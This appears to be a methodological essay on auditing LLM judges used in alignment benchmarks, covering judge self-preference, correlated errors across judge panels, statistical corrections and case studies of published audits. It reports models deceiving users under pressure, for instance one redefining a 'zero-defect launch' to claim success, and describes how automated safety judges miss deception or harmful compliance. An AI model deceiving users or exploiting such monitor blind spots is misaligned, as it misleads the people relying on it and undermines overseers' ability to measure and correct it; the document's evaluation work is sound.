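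Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Part of this was deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Qwen model was less accurate on multiple choice (41% versus 51%). Accuracy on open questions may differ from accuracy on multiple choice, which could explain some of the discrepancy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem may not fade as judges improve.

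### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge can also favour its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more strongly it preferred that writing. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) checked this on tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were right. Judges still preferred their own wrong answers mainly on questions that they did badly on.

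A judge may show harmful self-preference because it can't solve the problem, rather than because it favours its own answers. If so, it may also fail to recognise other models' wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. When Llama 3.1 8B compared its own wrong answers on MMLU with better ones, it gave its own an average 36% probability of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers almost the same probability, so there was no sign of favouritism. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65%, 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

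Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline, though about half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant effect. For the open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better, so any errors those models shared with the judge counted as correct.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) similarly found that ten judges' raw preference for their own selections came from two judges that rated nearly everything highly and from real differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections above others' by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

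The evidence that judges favour models from their own family seems stronger. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers, with no judge rating its own. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers in 62% of comparisons, about 8 points more than the other three judges, who preferred them in 54%. Comparing the Qwen judge's 62% with its average of 46% for other families' answers would suggest a bias of 16 points, because that measure ignores the other judges' preference for Qwen answers. The Yi judge also favoured its own family by about 8 points, since the other judges preferred Yi answers only 42% of the time. The simpler measure would miss this bias, because the Yi judge preferred Yi answers about as often as other families' answers.

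All four model families got 3.4 to 8.4 points of extra support from their own judge. Controlling for quality with human verdicts barely changed the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items. Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge when the text came from its own family, and accounting for this in a statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%.

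A wrong answer marked as right inflates a benchmark score equally whether the judge favoured the model that wrote it or couldn't solve the problem. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a judge from another developer might remove the favouritism while probably still making many of the same errors on hard questions.

### When better models get lower scores

The earlier ranking reversal, in which a judge gave 96 points to a model that deserved 88 and 90 to one that deserved 94, follows a general rule.

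Let *a* be the share of yes-or-no questions that the judge answers correctly. Suppose a tested model gets all of those right, plus a further share *e*, so its true score is *a* + *e*. The judge marks only the extra correct answers as wrong, because the model's other answers all match the judge's. The reported score is therefore 1 − *e*, which falls by one point for every point of real improvement. Models that fit this description are ranked in exactly the reverse order, however many questions the benchmark has.

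Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that real classifiers come fairly close to this pattern, because the better one gets right most of what the worse one does. In an illustration on MMLU, they used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, to grade Claude Sonnet and two invented models. The invented models were copies of Claude's answers with enough mistakes corrected to raise accuracy by 5 points in one and 10 in the other. Both scored below Claude when graded against GPT-4's answers, and the more accurate of the two scored lower.

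The proof applies to a judge that compares each answer with its own. A judge that reads the reasoning or checks the evidence may recognise a good answer that it wouldn't have produced, so giving it more to check should help. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) measured the effect by copying verified records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital database and inserting one error into each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six judges then labelled the originals and the 416 faulty copies separately.

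When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. If an inserted error left the final answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty copy no more often than the original. When they also saw the agent's actions and the database's responses, they flagged faulty copies 81 percentage points more often than the originals, and the share of correct records they flagged fell to 7%. Logs of a tested model's actions would probably also help a judge detect deception.

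### What more judges add

A common remedy for one judge's systematic errors is to use several judges and take the majority verdict. Adding judges quickly makes the majority very accurate if their errors are independent, but helps much less if the errors are correlated.

Suppose *k* judges make errors with the same variance, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single judge. With *m* independent judges, it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

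$$m = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

All *k* votes count in full when φ is 0, and the whole panel is worth one vote when φ is 1. For values in between, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, however large the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets for natural language inference (tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each item. On the main dataset, φ averaged 0.39, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6.

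The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their error patterns hardly helped.

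All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Shared errors can therefore go unnoticed in benchmarks like C-SafeQA, where experts inspect only a fifth of the cases on which three models agree.

Judges from different developers still shared errors. Pairs from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for pairs from the same developer, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Simulated panels of ten people provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but Kohli created them by drawing ten labels at random from each item's hundred, so a real panel might do worse.

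Li, Yu and Li (2026) later found similar results with newer models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. They tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of task, and measured the panel's effective size in three ways.

| What the measure compares | Effective size of 32 judges |
|---|---:|
| Errors against the majority human label | 2.0 to 2.2 |
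| How closely the panel's mix of labels matches people's | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| How varied the judges' deviations from people's labels are | 4.2 to 6.5 |

The first measure is the most relevant for a benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts. The formula gives average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49 for these sizes, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges. The larger panel included several models from most developers, which may partly explain its higher correlations.

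Both studies have limits as evidence about alignment benchmarks. Language inference differs from reading a long transcript for deception, and a third of each sample consisted of the items on which people disagreed most. On such items, the majority label may be just a popular opinion, so a judge that departs from it isn't clearly wrong. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because Kohli's nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Li and colleagues also tested 32 judges on the toxicity of online comments, and the three measures ranged from 1.5 to 2.8.

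Judges with a different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Mistakes in the human labels could account for some of this agreement.

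A panel can still be useful, especially if its members make different errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate ones whose errors differed more. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, some replacement improved accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and increased the variety of the judges' errors by 25% to 56%. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new data. A panel is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli points out that identifying the best one requires correct labels.

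Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. Ghafouri combined the language-model judges with a rule-based program that had access to the full hospital record, and together they caught 97% of the inserted errors. The program had an advantage because Ghafouri had also used it to select the correct records, and it checked for many of the kinds of error that were inserted. Few such rules exist for detecting deception.

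A panel can fail even when its members' errors are independent. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of the first model's deception and 50% of the second's, and each clears 95% of honest transcripts. A majority vote would catch 90% of the first model's deception and nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would still catch only 50% of the second model's deception, because voting doesn't help when each judge misses half the cases. The measured deception rates would be 9.6% and 5.7%, so the false gap between the models would grow from 3 points to 4.

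### What agreement between judges cannot reveal

If people read only the transcripts on which two judges disagree, they miss the errors that the judges share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how common such errors are. They had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and measured how often both accepted the same false statement. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of shared error is

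$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The same formula applies to missed deception. If two judges each miss 20% of 500 deceptive transcripts and their errors are independent, they will both miss about 20 of the same transcripts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they will both miss about 51 of the same transcripts, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal any of these.

Gorbett and colleagues looked for a way to detect such errors without human labels. They gave each model pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that accept the same pair share an error.

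But two models can also both accept the false statement and reject the true one. Their answers are then consistent, just like those of two models that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can't establish how often this happens, because swapping which statement is true would turn correct agreement into shared error without changing any verdict. Asking a judge whether a deceptive transcript is honest, and then whether it is deceptive, won't expose the mistake if the judge gets both answers wrong.

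One study tested 15 open models on five datasets. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset, while the check for contradictions could prove an error in only 2% to 11%. The study also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether a statement was true. Pairing classifiers from different model families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed the rate of shared error. With one type of classifier, that rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them; with another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

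A detector that also used the models' activations could rank statements the models jointly accepted by their risk of being false. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar data, but only about 65% on new datasets. A team could use such a ranking to have people read more of the high-risk transcripts, as long as every transcript keeps a known chance of selection.

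Judges can also agree on a rating for reasons that people don't share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models described themselves on a questionnaire with ratings of their behaviour. Language-model judges' ratings matched the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same responses did not. A researcher who used only the judges would have concluded that the questionnaire measured behaviour. Adding more judges or reporting how well they agreed wouldn't have corrected this mistake.

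### Auditing each model

An audit remains valid when the judge shares errors with the models it grades, as long as people read a random sample of each model's transcripts. PPI and PPI++ correct the judge's average error on each model, whatever caused it, and the early-stopping intervals of Gao and colleagues also remain valid. But shared errors reduce how much human work the judge can save.

In the example, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's labels is 0.46 for the first model and 0.21 for the second. To estimate the first model's rate to within 2 points, the team needs 505 human labels. For the second model, it needs about 707, compared with 865 without the judge. The judge therefore saves the least human labelling on the model whose deception it is worst at recognising. Even a judge without this problem can rarely reduce the number of human labels needed by more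 than half.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking the judge against correct labels separately for each model it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a ranking will be correct if the bias remaining in each model's score is less than half the smallest true gap between any two models. This has to hold for every model because one badly biased score can put two models in the wrong order.

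A judge's family doesn't reliably indicate which models need an audit. In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, came from the same family as Gemma 3. On biology questions, its Youden's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's, but the unrelated judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar difference. On mathematics questions, Gemma 4's values were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.67. A team that tested the judge only on mathematics, or ruled out only judges from the same family, would have missed the difference on biology questions.

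A small audit may also miss a difference in the judge's sensitivity between two models. In the example, people reviewing 200 random transcripts from each model would find about 20 deceptive ones per model. With that many, a standard test would detect the difference between sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.50 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 400 transcripts per model. The team should therefore correct each model's score using the human labels for that model's transcripts, whether or not the test finds a difference.

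Correcting each model's score separately with 200 labels per model would give an estimated gap of zero on average, with a margin of about 5 points. The team would then know not to announce that the second model is more honest, but they couldn't rule out a real difference of 3 points. Ruling that out would take around 540 labels per model. If the budget is limited, labels are most useful for models with close scores, since a few points of judge bias are unlikely to reverse a gap of 20 points.

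Planted errors like Ghafouri's let a team look for blind spots with fewer transcripts. The team inserts a known deception into copies of honest transcripts from each model and counts how many the judge catches. Every altered copy is deceptive, so 40 copies provide as many deceptive cases as 400 random transcripts would at a base rate of 10%. But invented deceptions may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so although this test can show that the judge has a blind spot, the team still needs a random sample of the model's real transcripts to correct the published rate.

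## Judging a published audit, with cases from alignment benchmarks

Most people who use a benchmark score had no part in the audit behind it and have to work out how wrong the score might be from a paragraph in the methods section or an appendix. That paragraph often gives little detail. Arawjo cites a review that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Still, a few published figures and some arithmetic can often show which of a paper's conclusions are safe.

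### Questions for a published audit

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How did the team choose the items people read? | Human labels give a rate only if every item had a known chance of selection. |
| How many of them came from each tested model? | The judge may make different errors on different models. |
| Did people label before seeing the judge's verdict? | If not, the agreement figure is probably too high. |
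| How common was the behaviour in the audit and in the benchmark? | Agreement and kappa at one base rate don't carry over to another. |
| Are false alarms and misses reported separately? | The judge's bias is the difference between them. |
| Did the team correct the published rate? | An uncorrected rate keeps the judge's bias, whatever the agreement. |
| What does the interval include? | It should reflect the number of human labels as well as the number of test items, as Lee and colleagues recommend. |

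Few audits do well on all seven, and some conclusions don't require it. A reader can start from the conclusion and work out how large an error by the judge would overturn it. If the judge disagrees with people on 7% of one group's responses and 5% of another's, it can distort the difference between the groups by at most 12 percentage points on those responses. An error of that size could erase a reported difference of 5 points but not one of 50.

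### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits the judges that researchers use to count how often models comply with harmful requests. Its main finding is that these judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests. The audit contains 6,642 human labels (one passage says 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642).

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. They collected responses from four open models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, in five settings, one with unmodified requests and four adversarial. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people read only those it flagged.

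Human labels ran from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. An attempt to comply could count as harmful even if its information was wrong. The researchers labelled the first batch, and outside labellers, who had to pass a ten-item quiz, labelled the second. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful, with an interval of about 88% to 98%.

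They then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, on 2,746 of these responses. Half the responses in each combination of model and setting were harmful and half were harmless, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

Accuracy depended on the tested model as well as the setting. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. With an average of 137 responses per combination, this 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance could explain much of it. Changing the threshold for flagging a response didn't make the judges reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending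 on the setting.

These figures describe a difficult subset, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which nearly any judge would classify correctly. Suppose a judge correctly labels 4,000 plain refusals among 5,000 responses and guesses on the other 1,000. It is right 90% of the time overall, but an audit of only those 1,000 would put its accuracy at 50%. The result is therefore compatible with the high agreement that earlier papers reported on mixed test sets, but it shows that such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on the responses that determine a compliance rate.

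StrongREJECT's own flags were mostly wrong. People called 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round. But it also reports that the number of responses fell from level 1 to level 5, in which case levels 1 and 2 must hold at least two fifths of them.)

False flags distort results most under the usual scoring rule, which counts a request as a success if the judge flags any response to it. One adversarial setting produces up to 10,000 responses per request. A judge that wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would almost certainly flag at least one of those 10,000, even if the model never complied.

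Each corrected rate is the reported rate multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that people confirmed. At the pooled precision of 22%, a reported rate of 50% would become 11%. For Gemma 3 1B, the setting with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

Like any correction from flagged items alone, this one can only lower a rate. In the worked example, it would give 8% instead of the true 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* defends reading only flagged responses on grounds of cost, since most cleared responses really are refusals. But if people had used a small share of the labels to check 300 random cleared responses and found none harmful, the researchers could have said that fewer than 1% of cleared responses were harmful. Even 1% would matter when there are thousands of responses per request, so we can be less sure that the corrected ranking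 is right than that the raw one is wrong.

Precision is also measured per response, while the reported rate counts requests. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, one flagged response means a 22% chance that the model actually complied with the request. The chance is 71% with five flagged responses and 92% with ten. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the real chance would rise more slowly. The paper sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

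The paper also offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. Because the researchers picked these requests for their high measured accuracy, some of that improvement is luck and would disappear on new responses. A benchmark limited to requests that are easy to judge also measures something narrower than the original. Adding judges wouldn't solve the problem either, since on some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

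The audit gives strong evidence that a StrongREJECT flag is a weak sign of harm in these settings, and that raw flag rates can rank the settings wrongly. It can't establish how often the models complied, because that requires knowing how many compliant responses StrongREJECT missed. Each model has at least 785 labels, but they all come from the same 100 requests, so they carry less information than labels on 785 separate requests would.

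### A thousand labels on research misconduct

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Each of its 270 scenarios has a benign version and four that ask for misconduct, from most overt to most covert. GPT-5.5 was the main judge of 21,600 responses from 16 models. On average, models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert ones.

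Three annotators independently labelled a stratified sample of 1,000 responses for the audit. The judge, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.857 with their consensus. The annotators' kappas with one another ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, so the judge agreed with the consensus about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

Judge errors can't explain the whole 51-point fall in refusals. When refusals make up about half of the labels, a kappa of 0.857 means disagreement on about 7% of responses, or 70 of the 1,000. If each version of the scenarios supplied a fifth of the sample, these disagreements would account for at most 35 points of the gap, even if all 70 involved the most overt or most covert requests and widened it. Allowing for sampling error in the 7% raises that maximum to about 44 points, which is still less than 51.

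The smaller differences don't pass the same test. The refusal rate was 55.5% for the overt version and 45.4% for the covert one, and unevenly distributed errors could produce that 10-point gap. Comparisons between models have even less support, because an even spread over 16 models gives about 62 human labels per model, and only 12 or 13 for each version.

Agreement that a model refused also doesn't show that it should have refused. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the most covert versions of the prompts under instructions to make the misconduct less obvious. Some of them may have become requests that an honest researcher could make, and the right response to those would be to help. Three annotators checked that the benign prompts were benign. A similar check of the most covert prompts would strengthen the headline finding more than another thousand labels on the responses.

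Meguimtsop and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge. It agreed with GPT-5.5 more closely (kappa 0.942) than either judge agreed with people. The figures come from different sets of responses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the judges depart from the human labels in similar ways. There was little sign of favouritism towards either judge's own developer. GPT-5.5 labelled about 1 percentage point more of OpenAI's responses as refusals than Claude did, and 0.1 points more of Anthropic's.

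### A hundred labels and three candidate judges

For SWE-DeceptionBench, Liu and colleagues compared three candidate judges on the same 100 human labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched 88 of the labels, GLM-5.2 matched 89 and Kimi-K2.6 matched 94, so they chose Kimi. The ordinary 95% interval for 94 out of 100 runs from about 87% to 97%, but it doesn't account for Kimi being chosen as the best of three on these same labels.

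Picking the judge with the highest measured agreement inflates that figure, just as choosing between prompts does. Suppose all three judges agreed with people 90% of the time, and each measured score had a standard error of about 3 points. If the judges' errors were independent, the highest of the three scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller if the judges make similar mistakes or if Kimi really is better than the others.

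The labels don't establish whether Kimi is a better judge than GLM. Kimi was right on five more responses, but even in the case most favourable to it, where it was also right on every response GLM got right, a standard paired test gives a *p*-value of 0.06. Choosing Kimi was still reasonable, since a team has to pick some judge, but its agreement rate should be measured on new labels.

The audit is good enough to support the largest differences in the benchmark. The paper uses "active deception" for cases where a model recognises that a request is impossible but presents it as achievable. Without added pressure, the rate was 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 90.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a gap of 88 points that labelling errors could not plausibly close. But the audit is too small to support a ranking of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose rate was 3.3%. The two models differ by one response in 120, and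 the audit included only about 14 responses per model across both kinds of deception.

The effect of pressure is harder to judge. When the prompt threatened bad consequences for failure, active deception across all the models rose from 49.9% to 68.5%. Kimi disagreed with people on 4 of the 50 active-deception responses in the audit, or 8%. Disagreement at that rate could distort the difference by at most 16 points, less than the observed 18.6. But with only 50 labels, the disagreement rate could be as high as 19%, which could distort the difference by up to 38 points.

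Errors that large and one-sided seem unlikely, though pressure may change how hard a response is to judge. In one example, a user asked GPT-5.5 to prove that a system had no defects. Under pressure, the model redefined "zero-defect launch" as a release with no open blocking defects within the tests, and concluded that the system qualified. Liu and colleagues point out that a reviewer could miss the change of standard, so a judge could miss it too.

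Promising a reward raised active deception by 5.7 points, an increase that Kimi's labeling errors could easily produce. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, according to the paper's significance tests, but those tests don't account for errors in the labels. A second audit could draw equal numbers of responses from the neutral, reward and pressure conditions and check whether Kimi errs equally often in each.

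### An audit of the ranking

Some audits check whether people and the judge rank models in the same order. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that remember facts about their users between conversations. One part measures whether a stored belief makes the model sycophantic on questions that call for an objective answer. The median failure rate of 18 models on these items was about 97%.

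People reviewed all 500 test questions in the benchmark, but that review did not cover the judge's grades. To check the grades, six annotators assessed eight of the models. A Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into a score for each competitor, then ranked the eight. The human ranking had a correlation of −0.884 with the judge's failure rates for sycophancy (negative because a better model fails less). With eight models, the 95% interval for the size of that correlation is about 0.48 to 0.98.

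This is fair evidence that the benchmark roughly separates better models from worse ones. GPT-5.2, for example, failed on 59% of the sycophancy items, while 12 of the 18 models failed on more than 95%. But the audit can't support the 97% figure. As with Bloom, the correlation can be high even if the judge's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount. Any score of 3 or more out of 5 counts as a failure here, so such a shift could change the failure rate.

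The scoring rule amplifies such errors because a model fails an item if any of three responses fails. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of acceptable responses would fail a perfect model on 14% of items, and one that wrongly failed 20% would fail it on 49%. Pulipaka and colleagues chose the rule because a single bad response can do harm, which is reasonable, but it means the 97% is not the share of responses that were sycophantic. If the three responses were independent, a rate of 69% per response would produce it.

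To audit the absolute rate, people would need to score each response on the same 1-to-5 scale, or at least judge whether it fails. They would also need to read all three responses to an item, since they could not tell from only one whether the item should have failed.

### A judge that never reports compliance

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports a fault that an agreement figure can hide completely. Eight judges sorted the same responses to harmful requests into refusals, evasive answers, compliance and gibberish. The table shows how they labelled 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B, leaving out the few marked as gibberish.

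| Judge | Refusal | Evasive | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 584 | 155 | 161 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 591 | 144 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 |

Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label, so a team that relied on its labels would have reported a perfectly safe model. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the responses. The reference judge labeled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a judge that labeled every response a refusal would have reached 71.6% agreement.

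The small judges usually labeled compliant answers as evasive. The rubric associated evasion with features such as disclaimers and educational overviews, and the small judges seem to have responded to those features even when the answer contained the harmful information. The same thing happened on three other sets of 900 responses. Size doesn't fully explain the error, since the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS used the compliance label about as often as the much larger version. Bin Safi didn't test specially trained safety classifiers, yes-or-no rubrics or prompts that make the judge reason first, so the error may not occur with those.

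Counting the labels takes almost no effort and exposes the problem. Bin Safi proposes a rule for labels that some judge uses on at least 10% of responses. It flags any judge that uses such a label at most a third as often as the second-heaviest user, leaving out judges too inaccurate to serve as a comparison. Here the second-heaviest user of the compliance label is GPT-OSS 20B, with 164 uses, so the threshold is about 55. The rule therefore flags the three small judges but not Llama 3.3 70B. It needs several judges, but a reader who has only one judge's counts should still worry if that judge labeled 180 answers evasive and none compliant.

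The counts don't show which judge is right, and the reference is itself a language model. In a small human audit, annotators who did not know the study's hypotheses rated 89 of these responses, drawn from strata at different rates. After weighting, their labels put compliance at 28.2%, compared with 14.9% for the reference on the same items. Because of the unequal weights, the 89 labels are only as informative as 33 from a simple random sample, which gives an interval of about 16% to 45%. That interval rules out a compliance rate of zero but is too wide to determine which of the better judges is closest. The comparison is also less direct because the annotators' guidelines had six categories and the judges had four.

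### When analysis choices change the finding

Decisions a team makes after labelling can change the result, even with one judge and one set of responses. Bin Safi recorded the effects of three such decisions, made after Claude Opus 5 had labelled 900 responses. Some responses answered the harmless opposite of the request, for example by explaining how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Treating these as evasive rather than as refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. A rule for empty answers lowered it by 0.8 points, and reconciling three separate labelling sessions raised it by 8.2.

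Together, the decisions raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, but the compliance rate only from 21.8% to 22.0%. A paper that measured success by non-refusal could therefore have reported either 42% or 59% for the same model. Because each decision was defensible, a reader needs to know when the team made it.

The choice of significance test also matters. In Arawjo's essay example, six judges with "substantial agreement" produced a false difference between topics because the test used their uncorrected scores.

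Correcting the test with the 30 human-labelled essays per topic raised the *p*-value from 0.0002 to 0.31, which removed the false finding. To check that this wasn't luck, Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random draws of essays for human labelling. The judges' scores stayed the same, so the uncorrected test gave the false finding every time, even though the median kappa was a reassuring 0.63. With the correction, a researcher would have reported a difference in 3.7% of draws.

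Testing the human labels alone would also have led to a false report in 3.7% of draws. The correction therefore made the judges safe to use, but using them was no safer than leaving them out. It did improve precision, with 30 human labels per topic giving about as much as 47 would have without the judges.

A correction can also recover an effect that the judge's bias masks. In the synthetic example of a judge biased towards long answers, a correction with 15 human labels for each prompt gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points for the new prompt (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true improvement of 1.5. But the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of 60 random draws.

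### What a published audit should report

Official guidance is beginning to cover these matters. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency.

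According to Arawjo, NIST asks for confidence intervals in its draft and the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to mitigate judges' errors, but such guidance often doesn't recommend methods. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes adversarial safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusal, where several of the audits above had problems.

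The following checklist is based on the one that comes with evalstats. The label counts, rubric changes and repeat-run figures come from Bin Safi. The items on choosing the judge and combining responses address problems in the audits above.

- The judge's exact model version, settings and prompt, with the full rubric. If the rubric changed after labelling began, how far the change moved the rate.
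- How the team chose and tuned the judge, and whether any audit labels played a part.
- How the team drew the audit sample, each group's chance of selection, and the number of human labels for each tested model.
- Who the readers were, how the team recruited them, what they could see, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements.
- A table of judge labels against human labels for each model, and how often the judge used each label across the whole benchmark.
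- How often the judge changes its label when it grades the same response again.
- How many responses each test item received, and how the team combined them into a pass or fail.
- The squared correlation between judge and human labels, and the effective sample size.
- The raw rate, the corrected rate, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels.

Much of this fits in a few sentences. For the worked example, assuming two readers per transcript and a third to settle disputes, the central part could read:

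> The judge flagged 625 of 5,000 transcripts (12.5%) as deceptive. Two readers, who could not see its labels, independently labelled a simple random sample of 200, and a third settled their disagreements. The readers labelled 20 of the 200 deceptive. The judge had flagged 16 of these and 9 others. We used none of the 200 to choose or tune the judge. The PPI++ estimate of the deception rate is 10.0% (95% interval 6.9% to 13.1%), with an effective sample size of about 360.
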